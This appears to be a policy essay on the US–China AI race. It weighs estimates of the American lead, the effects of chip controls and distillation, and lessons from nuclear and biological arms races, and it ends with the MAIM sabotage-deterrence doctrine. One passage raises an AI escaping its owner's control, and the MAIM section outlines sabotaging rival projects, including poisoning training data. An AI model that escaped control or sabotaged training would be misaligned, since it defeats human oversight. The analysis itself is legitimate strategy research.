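- **Retaliating.** By May 2025 China had restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which The Cairo Review counts as a reply to American controls. A dispute over tariffs was going on at the same time, so chips were probably not the only cause.

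None of this is quite racing. A company that smuggles chips may only be trying to keep to the pace it had already planned. To show that pressure leads to racing, we would need evidence that Beijing expanded or accelerated its effort to build AGI because of the controls. No such evidence is public, but Chinese leaders probably wouldn't announce such a decision.

Even if the controls made China want to go faster, they also made it harder to do so. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese labs say a shortage of compute is one of the main limits on their progress and blame the controls for it, while the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media. Neither group is impartial, since the executives want to buy chips and the officials want America to give up the controls. According to the Cairo Review, DeepSeek's success in early 2025 showed how hard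 it was to slow Chinese companies down. But DeepSeek might have done better with more chips, and the controls can lengthen America's lead without stopping China.

China's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a more direct test, because the model showed a sudden American advantage in hacking. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that his country was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The quote shows alarm, but from only one analyst, and Anthropic selected it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 three months later, probably too soon for it to have been a response to Mythos, since a model that size takes so long to plan and train. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, could have been a response, but Moonshot deliberately reduced its hacking abilities, which a company racing to match Mythos would be unlikely to do.

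Beijing's public statements reveal little about how China would respond to a slowdown. When Amodei proposed his in September, Chen reports, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", but his quoted remarks do not address whether China might slow down too. Amodei had given China little reason to do so, since he wanted the slowdown to preserve the American lead. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst whom Chen interviewed, said that America would not constrain China's progress.

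The claim that American pressure makes China race has rather weak support so far. But it has not been tested hard, because the United States has restricted chips and talked about winning without openly launching a government crash programme to build superintelligence. China might react quite differently to such a programme.

### How many months

Epoch AI bases its seven-month average for the American lead on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The lead has ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI similarly estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

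Other researchers compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so this can substitute, imperfectly, for comparing China with America. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Moonshot's October model matched Anthropic's June model on three new hacking tests, though neither finished the hardest one. Moonshot had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities, but evidently not enough to keep it from matching the best closed models of four months earlier.

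| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models at hacking, most of 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| The same, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |

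The lower figures for 2026 suggest that the best Chinese models have recently been less than seven months behind. But new American models can widen the gap quickly. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The gap also varies widely between tasks, so a single number can mislead. Stanford's researchers put the best American and Chinese models near parity, with a gap of 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026). Kimi K3 also looked nearly level when it came out. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 19, by scaling01's count, and it ranked third on an independent index. But in the British and American test of its hacking abilities, it scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals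 in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap in hacking surely matters more for catastrophic risk than the gap in answering exam questions.

The real lead is longer than any of these measures suggests if American companies hold back stronger systems than Chinese companies do.

How much a lead protects people also depends on how they use it. The restricted release of Mythos Preview in April gave defenders a head start. By November, Epoch's researchers had used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. That is easier than finding unknown vulnerabilities, and the researchers could not repeat it with Chrome. Still, defenders had only about seven months between the first restricted model and a public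 one that could do serious damage.

### What more compute could buy

Anthropic wants America to lead China in AI by 12 to 24 months by 2028. The American lead has been as long as 14 months, but never close to 24. Anthropic thinks America can reach its target range because it has far more compute than China.

Bogaart and colleagues find that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times more compute than China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. It also cites an analysis of company plans, in which the total processing performance of Huawei's chips is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic did not produce either estimate, but it wants the policies they support.

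Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI compute added worldwide grows about 2.5-fold each year. If Nvidia's output grew at that rate and Huawei's output halved relative to Nvidia's in a year, Huawei's output would still rise by a quarter. China can therefore make more chips every year and still fall further behind, which is roughly what Anthropic expects. Chinese chipmakers lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits, and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

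Scott Alexander took a tenfold advantage in compute to be worth one to two years. On that conversion, and assuming that each further tenfold is worth the same again, the two ratios would give these leads:

| American compute relative to China's | Expected lead |
|---|---|
| 7 to 1 (the distribution since 2022) | 10 to 20 months |
| 11 to 1 (with tighter controls) | 12 to 25 months |

The lead in the second row is very close to Anthropic's goal. But the lead in the first row is well above the seven months Epoch has measured, so either the conversion overstates the lead or something besides compute is helping Chinese companies. Tightening controls from the first ratio to the second would add only two to five months. This comparison is rough because the ratios count compute in different ways, and the first leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the conversion is about right,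 stopping American advances from reaching China would have to close most of the gap between today's lead and Anthropic's goal.

### How the leader's advances reach the follower

In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese AI capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from America. The American part arrives through smuggled chips, distillation, theft, researchers who return to China, American models used as research assistants, and training environments (sets of practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error) bought from suppliers. They want to know how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if America slowed down, and that depends heavily on the size of the American part.

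**Distillation** is the best documented route. In one project that AsiaOne describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals because the result of one expensive query to an American model can be reused many times. Chinese companies have since developed software to automate the process and hired specialists to prepare the data.

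An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up as much as they had. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, and gave as much credit to engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Published examples do not show who is right. A February 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan still used GPT-4o, almost two years after OpenAI released it, but a company copying the newest American models would be unlikely to publish a paper about it. Distillation transfers only selected skills from the stronger model, and it still takes a good deal of compute. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

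Distillation will be hard to stop. It is legal and common around the world, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors. When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific.

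Smuggling gives China compute rather than knowledge, and each new generation of American chips gives smugglers a better product to sell. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

**Publication** spreads ideas even when a company reveals little, which is how OpenAI's o1 helped DeepSeek. Ideas also travel from China to the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers who build products on Chinese open models. This borrowing helps American companies behind the frontier more than those at it, so it probably does little to lengthen the lead.

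**Theft and hiring** leave fewer public traces. Stolen weights would give China a finished model at once and wipe out the lead in that model. A researcher who changes employers brings less information, but knowing which experiments failed could save a competitor months.

A simple model shows what these leaks do to a lead. Measure capability in months of American progress at today's speed, so that America advances by 1 a month. Let G be the gap, and suppose China's speed is

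v = h + kG

Here h is the speed it could manage alone, and kG is the speed it gains from American work, which is larger when the gap is larger because there is more to copy. The gap stops changing when China moves as fast as America. If America's speed is s, this happens when h + kG = s, so

G = (s − h)/k

Suppose h is 0.5 and the gap is steady at 7. Then k is 0.5/7, or about 0.07. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured h or k. After each change below, the gap settles at a new level:

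| | Gap in capability | Gap in months | China's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| America doubles its speed | 21 | 10.5 | 2 |
| America halves the leak (k) | 14 | 14 | 1 |

Doubling America's speed triples the gap in capability, but it eventually doubles China's speed too, even though nobody in Beijing has decided to race. Halving the leak produces a longer lead in months and speeds up neither country. Halving the leak is clearly better for someone who wants time for safety work, but doubling America's speed might be better for someone who wants military superiority, because it produces the larger gap in capability.

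The model also answers tilmanr and Schaeffer's question. A country that relies on copying cannot quickly overtake a leader that has stopped. If America stopped completely, China would have less and less to copy as it got closer, so its speed would fall from 1 towards 0.5 and it would catch up after 9.7 months instead of seven. If only a quarter of its speed did not depend on copying, catching up would take about 13 months.

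The model's biggest weakness is that it treats h as fixed. If American controls lead Beijing to spend much more on its own chips and research, h rises and the gap shrinks again. Anthropic thinks this effect will be small for years, because China has been spending heavily for a decade and is still short of chips. Copying may also stop increasing once the gap is wide enough, because a follower needs enough compute to use what it copies. In that case, tighter chip controls would reduce distillation too.

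### Why the same months may now mean more

The best evidence that AI progress has sped up, so that each month of a lead represents more progress, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing, staff and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

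METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

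METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

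The table applies these estimates to a seven-month lead, assuming that America held the faster pace for all seven months.

| American pace relative to the earlier one | Progress in a seven-month lead, in months at the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest estimate) | 7.7 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 9.8 |
| 1.9 (central estimate for Anthropic) | 13.3 |
| 2.9 (highest estimate) | 20.3 |

The 1.4 figure may be the best guide to a lead by the United States because it isn't limited to one company. By that figure, today's seven-month lead equals a lead of nearly ten months at the old pace.

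Epoch measures how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have reached now. Anyone planning a slowdown needs to know how long China would take to reach today's American level. The two are equal only if both countries move at the same speed. If America has been moving 1.9 times as fast as before and China still moves at the old pace, China would need 13.3 months to cover what America covered in seven months. Amodei's rule that a slowdown can last as long as the lead would then allow about a year instead of seven months.

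But nobody has published a similar estimate for a Chinese lab, and there is good reason to expect Chinese progress to speed up too. Within months, Chinese labs should have equivalents of the models that now help American researchers, and they already use American models in their own research. They may gain less because they will have less compute to run AI researchers on. If they match the American pace, the forward gap falls back to seven months.

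Faster progress could also explain why the lag has shortened on some measures. AISI put the lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, so the midpoint fell from 8 months to 5.5. If progress in hacking became about 1.45 times as fast over that period, the shorter lag would represent the same difference in ability. Epoch's figures fit this too. It finds that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024, which would make a four-month lag worth about five points, yet the average gap between open-weight and closed models this year was eight points. Large jumps between releases might account for some of that difference, but a shorter lag in months may not mean a smaller gap in ability.

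Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR could not publish it. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the redactions work, they protect the lead, but they also prevent outsiders, including allied governments, from judging how fast the leader is progressing. Chinese planners also have to guess, and they may overestimate the gap.

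## What earlier weapons races show

American leaders have had to decide several times whether to build a dangerous weapon without knowing how far a rival had progressed or how it would respond. In five such cases from the nuclear and biological arms races, later evidence has revealed much of what they did not know. Each case tests a different premise of the argument for a lead.

### When arming deters and when it provokes

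In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared two accounts of what happens when a state arms against a rival. In the deterrence account, the rival wants to expand and looks for weakness, so holding back encourages it, as concessions encouraged Hitler in the 1930s. In the spiral account, the rival mainly wants to be safe but takes the other side's weapons as proof of hostility. This creates a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Many historians think something like this spiral happened before 1914.

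Which account applies depends mostly on what the rival wants. Governments usually have to choose a policy before they know this, and they can learn little about it from the rival's build-up, because frightened and aggressive states both arm.

In a later paper on the security dilemma, Jervis added two conditions: whether attack has the advantage over defence, and whether other countries can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

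| | Attack and defence look the same | Attack and defence look different |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | The most dangerous case: even a state that only wants safety has to arm in ways that threaten others | A peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, but an aggressor may still win quickly |
| Defence has the advantage | States alarm each other, but each can be safe without making the others much less safe | The safest case |

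He thought nuclear weapons could in effect give defence the advantage. A country that can retaliate after any attack does not need to be able to stop one, and it is little affected if the other side adds a few more missiles.

### The Manhattan Project and the German bomb

The American atomic bomb began as an attempt to build one before Nazi Germany did. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, saying that such a bomb might be possible (Einstein, 1939). The letter's evidence of German interest was slight. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating some American uranium research. Roosevelt responded cautiously, setting up a committee and giving the physicists $6,000 (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The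 full industrial effort began two years later, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

Germany did have a uranium project, so the fear was reasonable. But in 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the research small. From then on, America was racing a country that had largely stopped competing. The Americans learned this in late 1944, when a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos captured German papers in Strasbourg. After Germany surrendered, the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, a house near Cambridge. When the scientists heard the news of Hiroshima, several at first refused to believe it.

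Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, quotes him as writing that he never envisaged using it, "not even against the Germans". For that purpose, the Allies needed a bomb by the time Germany had one, but they didn't need a long lead. By his own account in the profile *Joseph Rotblat*, he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned. According to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him, American officials nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone.

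Miller calls Joseph Rotblat the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project on ethical grounds. In his 1985 article about leaving, Rotblat recalled why others had stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

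The Manhattan Project counts against assuming that a feared rival is racing. Hitler's aims fitted the deterrence account as well as any leader's have, yet his government was not making a serious attempt to build the bomb. A country can be hostile and capable without having decided to race, and this may also be true of China and superintelligence. The case does not show that America was wrong to start, since a German monopoly would have been terrible and nobody could rule it out in 1941. But it suggests that a government that speeds up out of fear should keep checking whether the fear is justified, and decide in advance what to do if it isn't. The warning in *The Manhattan Trap* about provoking a rival applies better to the years after 1945.

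### The American monopoly and the Baruch Plan

For four years after Hiroshima, America was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for giving them up. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, from mining onwards, and inspect all countries. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. America would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing bombs once the system was working.

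The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls later. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while America still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, America would have had to disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Neither side would accept the risk it was asking the other to take, and Baruch's plan failed.

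The monopoly did not make Stalin more accommodating elsewhere either. York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that a 1948 coup in Czechoslovakia installed a government subservient to Moscow. That year the Soviet Union also began a blockade of West Berlin, which it ended after 11 months. The bomb may have helped to deter something worse, but nobody knows whether Stalin was planning it. Meanwhile, his highest scientific priority was an atomic bomb to counter American nuclear power, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. With help from spies, Soviet scientists tested one on 29 August 1949.

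In July 1949, American intelligence analysts thought the most probable date for a first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one that August, so the analysts had overestimated the remaining American lead by nearly four years. A country that plans to use a lead in AI to proceed more cautiously could also overestimate how much time it has.

The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent for Aschenbrenner's idea of getting far ahead and then offering China a deal. In both, the follower gives up its programme first and relies on the leader to keep its promises afterwards. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that America's lead in 1946 was too small to be decisive, since the United States had only about ten bombs and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. Superintelligence might give its owner far more leverage. But the American monopoly shows that being the only country with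 a terrible weapon is not by itself enough to get a rival to accept one's terms.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet test led the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, to review its whole programme. In a memorandum in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949), the Commission asked President Truman whether America should develop a "Super", or hydrogen bomb, that could destroy 100 square miles or more.

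The commission had already consulted its scientific advisers. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. None of the eight members present supported such an effort. They saw the bomb as a weapon for killing civilians, and they explained that once the problem of igniting the fuel was solved, its power would be limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry, because extra fuel was cheap.

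Six members wanted America to promise unconditionally never to build the hydrogen bomb. They expected their country to be safe even if the Soviet Union built one, because America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb. They also thought that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from developing its own, and that the Soviet Union was far from certain to succeed within a decade.

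The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but made their proposal depend on the Soviet response. America would invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop hydrogen bombs. Even without inspectors, it could probably detect another country's test, and the whole committee explained that nobody could be confident a design worked without testing it. If a country cheated, America could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

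The committee advised America to give up one especially dangerous line of work while keeping up the strength that made it safe to do so. The same report recommended studying new plants to make more fissile material, intensifying work on tactical atomic weapons, and continuing a programme to boost ordinary atomic bombs. Some people now similarly want to limit self-improving AI but not AI in general.

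Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb and announced the decision on 31 January 1950. By an aide's later account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when they said yes, he replied that America had no choice. He took the Soviet Union's ability to build the bomb as enough to conclude that it would.

In this case he was probably right. Goncharov, a historian of the Soviet hydrogen bomb project, traces its ideas to a September 1945 memo that proposed using the heat of an atomic explosion to fuse light elements. Espionage helped the early theoretical work, but Soviet scientists developed many of the important ideas independently. In June 1948, 19 months before Truman's announcement, the government assigned the physicist Igor Tamm to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. In February 1950, within a month of the announcement, it adopted resolutions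 on developing the weapon. The Soviet project therefore began before Truman's decision, though the decision may have sped it up.

Sakharov, who became a dissident and a campaigner for disarmament, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin. Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued either way. His testimony is strong because he had no wish to justify the arms race. But he was a young physicist in 1950 and did not take part in Stalin's decisions. His view is also stronger evidence against the majority's unilateral promise than against the offer Fermi and Rabi wanted. America never made that offer, and if Stalin had refused it, Truman would have lost little time.

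Whether America could have afforded to wait is a separate matter. The first American hydrogen device, Mike, exploded in November 1952, 33 months after Truman's decision. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*, its first full-fledged hydrogen bomb in 1955. Suppose America had started only after the 1953 test and worked at the same pace:

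| | Actual American date | Date if America had waited | Soviet full-fledged test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large hydrogen explosion | November 1952 | May 1956 | November 1955 |
| First test of a design suitable for aircraft | March 1954 | September 1957 | November 1955 |

America would have been six months behind on one measure and almost two years behind on the other. It would still have had a large stock of atomic bombs, including a type it tested in 1952 at 500 kilotons, slightly more powerful than the Soviet bomb of August 1953. York, a physicist and former head of an American weapons laboratory, concluded that the committee had been basically correct.

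His view and Sakharov's are compatible. The Soviet Union would probably not have matched American restraint, but America could probably have survived holding back alone, because it could still retaliate. In Jervis's terms, defence already had the advantage. Anyone applying this to AI has to say what would protect a country that held back while its rival did not.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that October it launched the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then boasted about his missiles for years, and in February 1959 he announced that his country had organised their mass production. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, the agency's analysts accepted this as fact. The American press went further. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic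 Missile Threat of 1960*, a later intelligence memoir, recalls reports that credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of operational launchers when America had none. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a major issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

The secret estimates were more careful but still far too high. In August 1960 American intelligence had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was building ICBMs, and could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. So analysts reasoned from what they took to be Soviet strategy and what Soviet factories could produce. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* reproduces the resulting estimate, in which the agencies could not agree and chose among three illustrative programmes.

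Better photographs settled most of the dispute a year later. The first fully successful spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable coverage than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they cut their estimates sharply. The table gives numbers of Soviet ICBM launchers from the August 1960 estimate, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and a later estimate that the State Department has also published.

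| Who estimated, and when | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, May 1961 | 50–100 | Possibly as many as 450 |
| Air Force, dissenting, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later estimate, for October 1963 | | 105–120 |

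The CIA's 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was six to 15 times the September estimate. Even the Army and Navy, the least alarmed, forecast nearly twice as many launchers for mid-1963 as analysts counted that October. The September estimate was about right for 1963. Bird and Bird conclude that the gap was in America's favour by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

Several things pushed up estimates of the Soviet missile force. Khrushchev was bluffing about its size, as the spy Oleg Penkovsky reported in 1961. The Air Force made the highest estimates and had the most to gain from a large Soviet force, because it would get much of the money to counter one. It also based its estimates on the assumption that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and would build whatever that required. The Army's intelligence chief objected in 1960 that the failure to find launch sites was itself evidence, and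 that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

The mistake was expensive. After the Soviet launches of 1957, America started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and it eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev bluffed to make the Soviet Union look strong, but the bluff helped provoke a build-up that left the country further behind. This fits the spiral account, though both sides were responding partly to things that did not exist.

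The Soviet threat to America's European allies was real, although American politicians had exaggerated the danger to their own country. The September estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of those allies, and the new photographs strongly supported that figure.

The case is a reason to be wary of estimates from those who benefit from a race, including military services and AI companies. But while American intelligence tended to overestimate a rival that boasted, it also tended to underestimate one that kept quiet, and it expected the Soviet atomic bomb later than it came.

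### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. Over the next three years the government destroyed its stocks in front of reporters, and in April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention banning such weapons. Some time between 1969 and 1971, however, Soviet leaders secretly decided to build a much larger programme that would use the new techniques of genetic engineering. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the programme, describes more than forty sites run by its main organisation, Biopreparat.

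The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of unilateral restraint going unmatched, but the reasons for the Soviet decision are more complicated than restraint inviting cheating. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) identifies six factors: an older programme with its own defenders, a civilian industry that could serve as cover, scientists who wanted money, a military habit of copying Western technology, calculations about war with America and China, and a good chance of keeping the programme secret.

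Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the top of the Communist Party, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind. He reportedly said, though the quotation may be apocryphal, that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Former weapons scientists largely agreed that he was the most influential advocate of the new weapons programme. He could argue that the Americans were likely to turn genetic engineering into weapons. Fear of a rival therefore helped people who mainly wanted research funding, and it may also help people who want money for AI.

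Soviet officials also had trouble believing that America had ended its biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing, so the Soviet Union had to have one too. Senior intelligence officers probably knew this was false. An American deception campaign in the late 1960s had made the claim easier to believe by implying that America had a secret biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" in a history summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

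If Soviet planners were partly responding to an American programme that did not exist, a real one is unlikely to have reassured them. America also lost little by Nixon's decision, since the government had concluded that biological weapons were not militarily useful, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. So the case is good evidence that a rival may not follow an example and that a ban without inspections may not hold, but much weaker evidence that America should have continued its programme. All of this is uncertain because the Soviet documents remain classified and the scientists who talked were not cleared to know how their leaders had decided. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or against whom it meant to use them.

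Biological weapons also come close to Jervis's most dangerous case. A vaccine laboratory looks much like a weapons laboratory, so a country can easily hide a weapons program and would struggle to prove that it had ended one.

### Where AI differs

Governments owned all of these weapons programmes and could cancel them, as Nixon did. Private companies build the most advanced AI, and they have customers and investors who want them to continue whatever China does. The Manhattan Project kept going after its original reason had disappeared, even though the bomb had no commercial use. AI companies have much stronger reasons to continue. But a law could make a private company accept outside inspectors, which a secret military programme would resist.

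AI also spreads faster than nuclear weapons did. Soviet spies learned a great deal about the American atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until four years after America did, partly because it had to build the industry that makes the explosive material. Chips are a similar bottleneck for AI, yet Chinese companies have trailed American ones by only months. Giving up a weapon can also spread knowledge of how to make it. After America gave up biological weapons, it declassified many of its old documents, and Soviet engineers appear to have copied an American bomblet from them. Developers who publish the details of dangerous AI capabilities to help with safety run the same risk.

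It is also harder to tell whether a rival has stopped work on AI than on nuclear weapons, and in this respect AI is more like biology. Fermi and Rabi could rely on a nuclear test being detected, and satellites later made it possible to count launchers. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it is training a more dangerous model or serving customers.

The most important difference is that an AI might escape its owner's control. A hydrogen bomb does not act by itself, and Truman did not have to worry that America would lose control of it while developing it. The committee's plan for safe restraint also relied on the threat of retaliation, which can deter a government but not an AI that no government controls.

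Pathogens are the better comparison, and the Soviet record with them is not encouraging. In 1937 a scientist working on a plague vaccine at a Soviet military institute unknowingly infected himself, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died. The authorities moved the institute to an island and continued the work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the programme continued for more than a decade afterwards. A state that can be harmed by its own weapon has a selfish reason to be careful, but the Soviet Union responded to these accidents by hiding the work better and continuing it.

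## Attack, sabotage or agreement between the rivals

Besides trying to go faster, a country that is behind in AI can attack or sabotage the leader's projects, threaten to do so, or try to negotiate limits that bind both sides. Data centres are already military targets. Iran struck several of Amazon's in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, while it was fighting the United States.

### Deterrence by sabotage

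In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could stop any country from using AI to dominate the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished.

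Rivals would have two reasons to do this. If the project succeeded, its owner could dominate them, and if its owner lost control of the AI, they would suffer too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to escalate roughly as follows:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, for example by tampering with training data so that the finished model disappoints. The model here is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
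3. Hackers openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that a data centre depends on.
4. Missiles destroy the data centres, though the paper considers this step probably unnecessary.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of deterrence already exists, because a data centre above ground is easy to hit and burying one would be slow and very expensive. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want better cyberweapons, so that states don't have to resort to missiles, and enough openness about data centres for rivals to tell an ordinary AI service from a bid for dominance.

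*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a moratorium because armies want the abilities it would ban, and because a treaty without verification could not be enforced. It also rejects an American crash programme to win a monopoly because, much as *The Manhattan Trap* argues, China could see the programme under way and would not wait for it to finish.

If "Superintelligence Strategy" is right about mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a lead is useful only up to a point. Rivals might tolerate a seven-month American lead, but a lead that looked decisive would invite sabotage. MAIM also conflicts with part of Aschenbrenner's plan, since he wants the government to secure the laboratories, while MAIM works only if rivals can still sabotage them.

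### Whether the threat is credible

A nuclear attack is a single, unmistakable event, whereas AI improves gradually. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney stress that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence. They fear that a race for superintelligence could lead to confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are much less clear.

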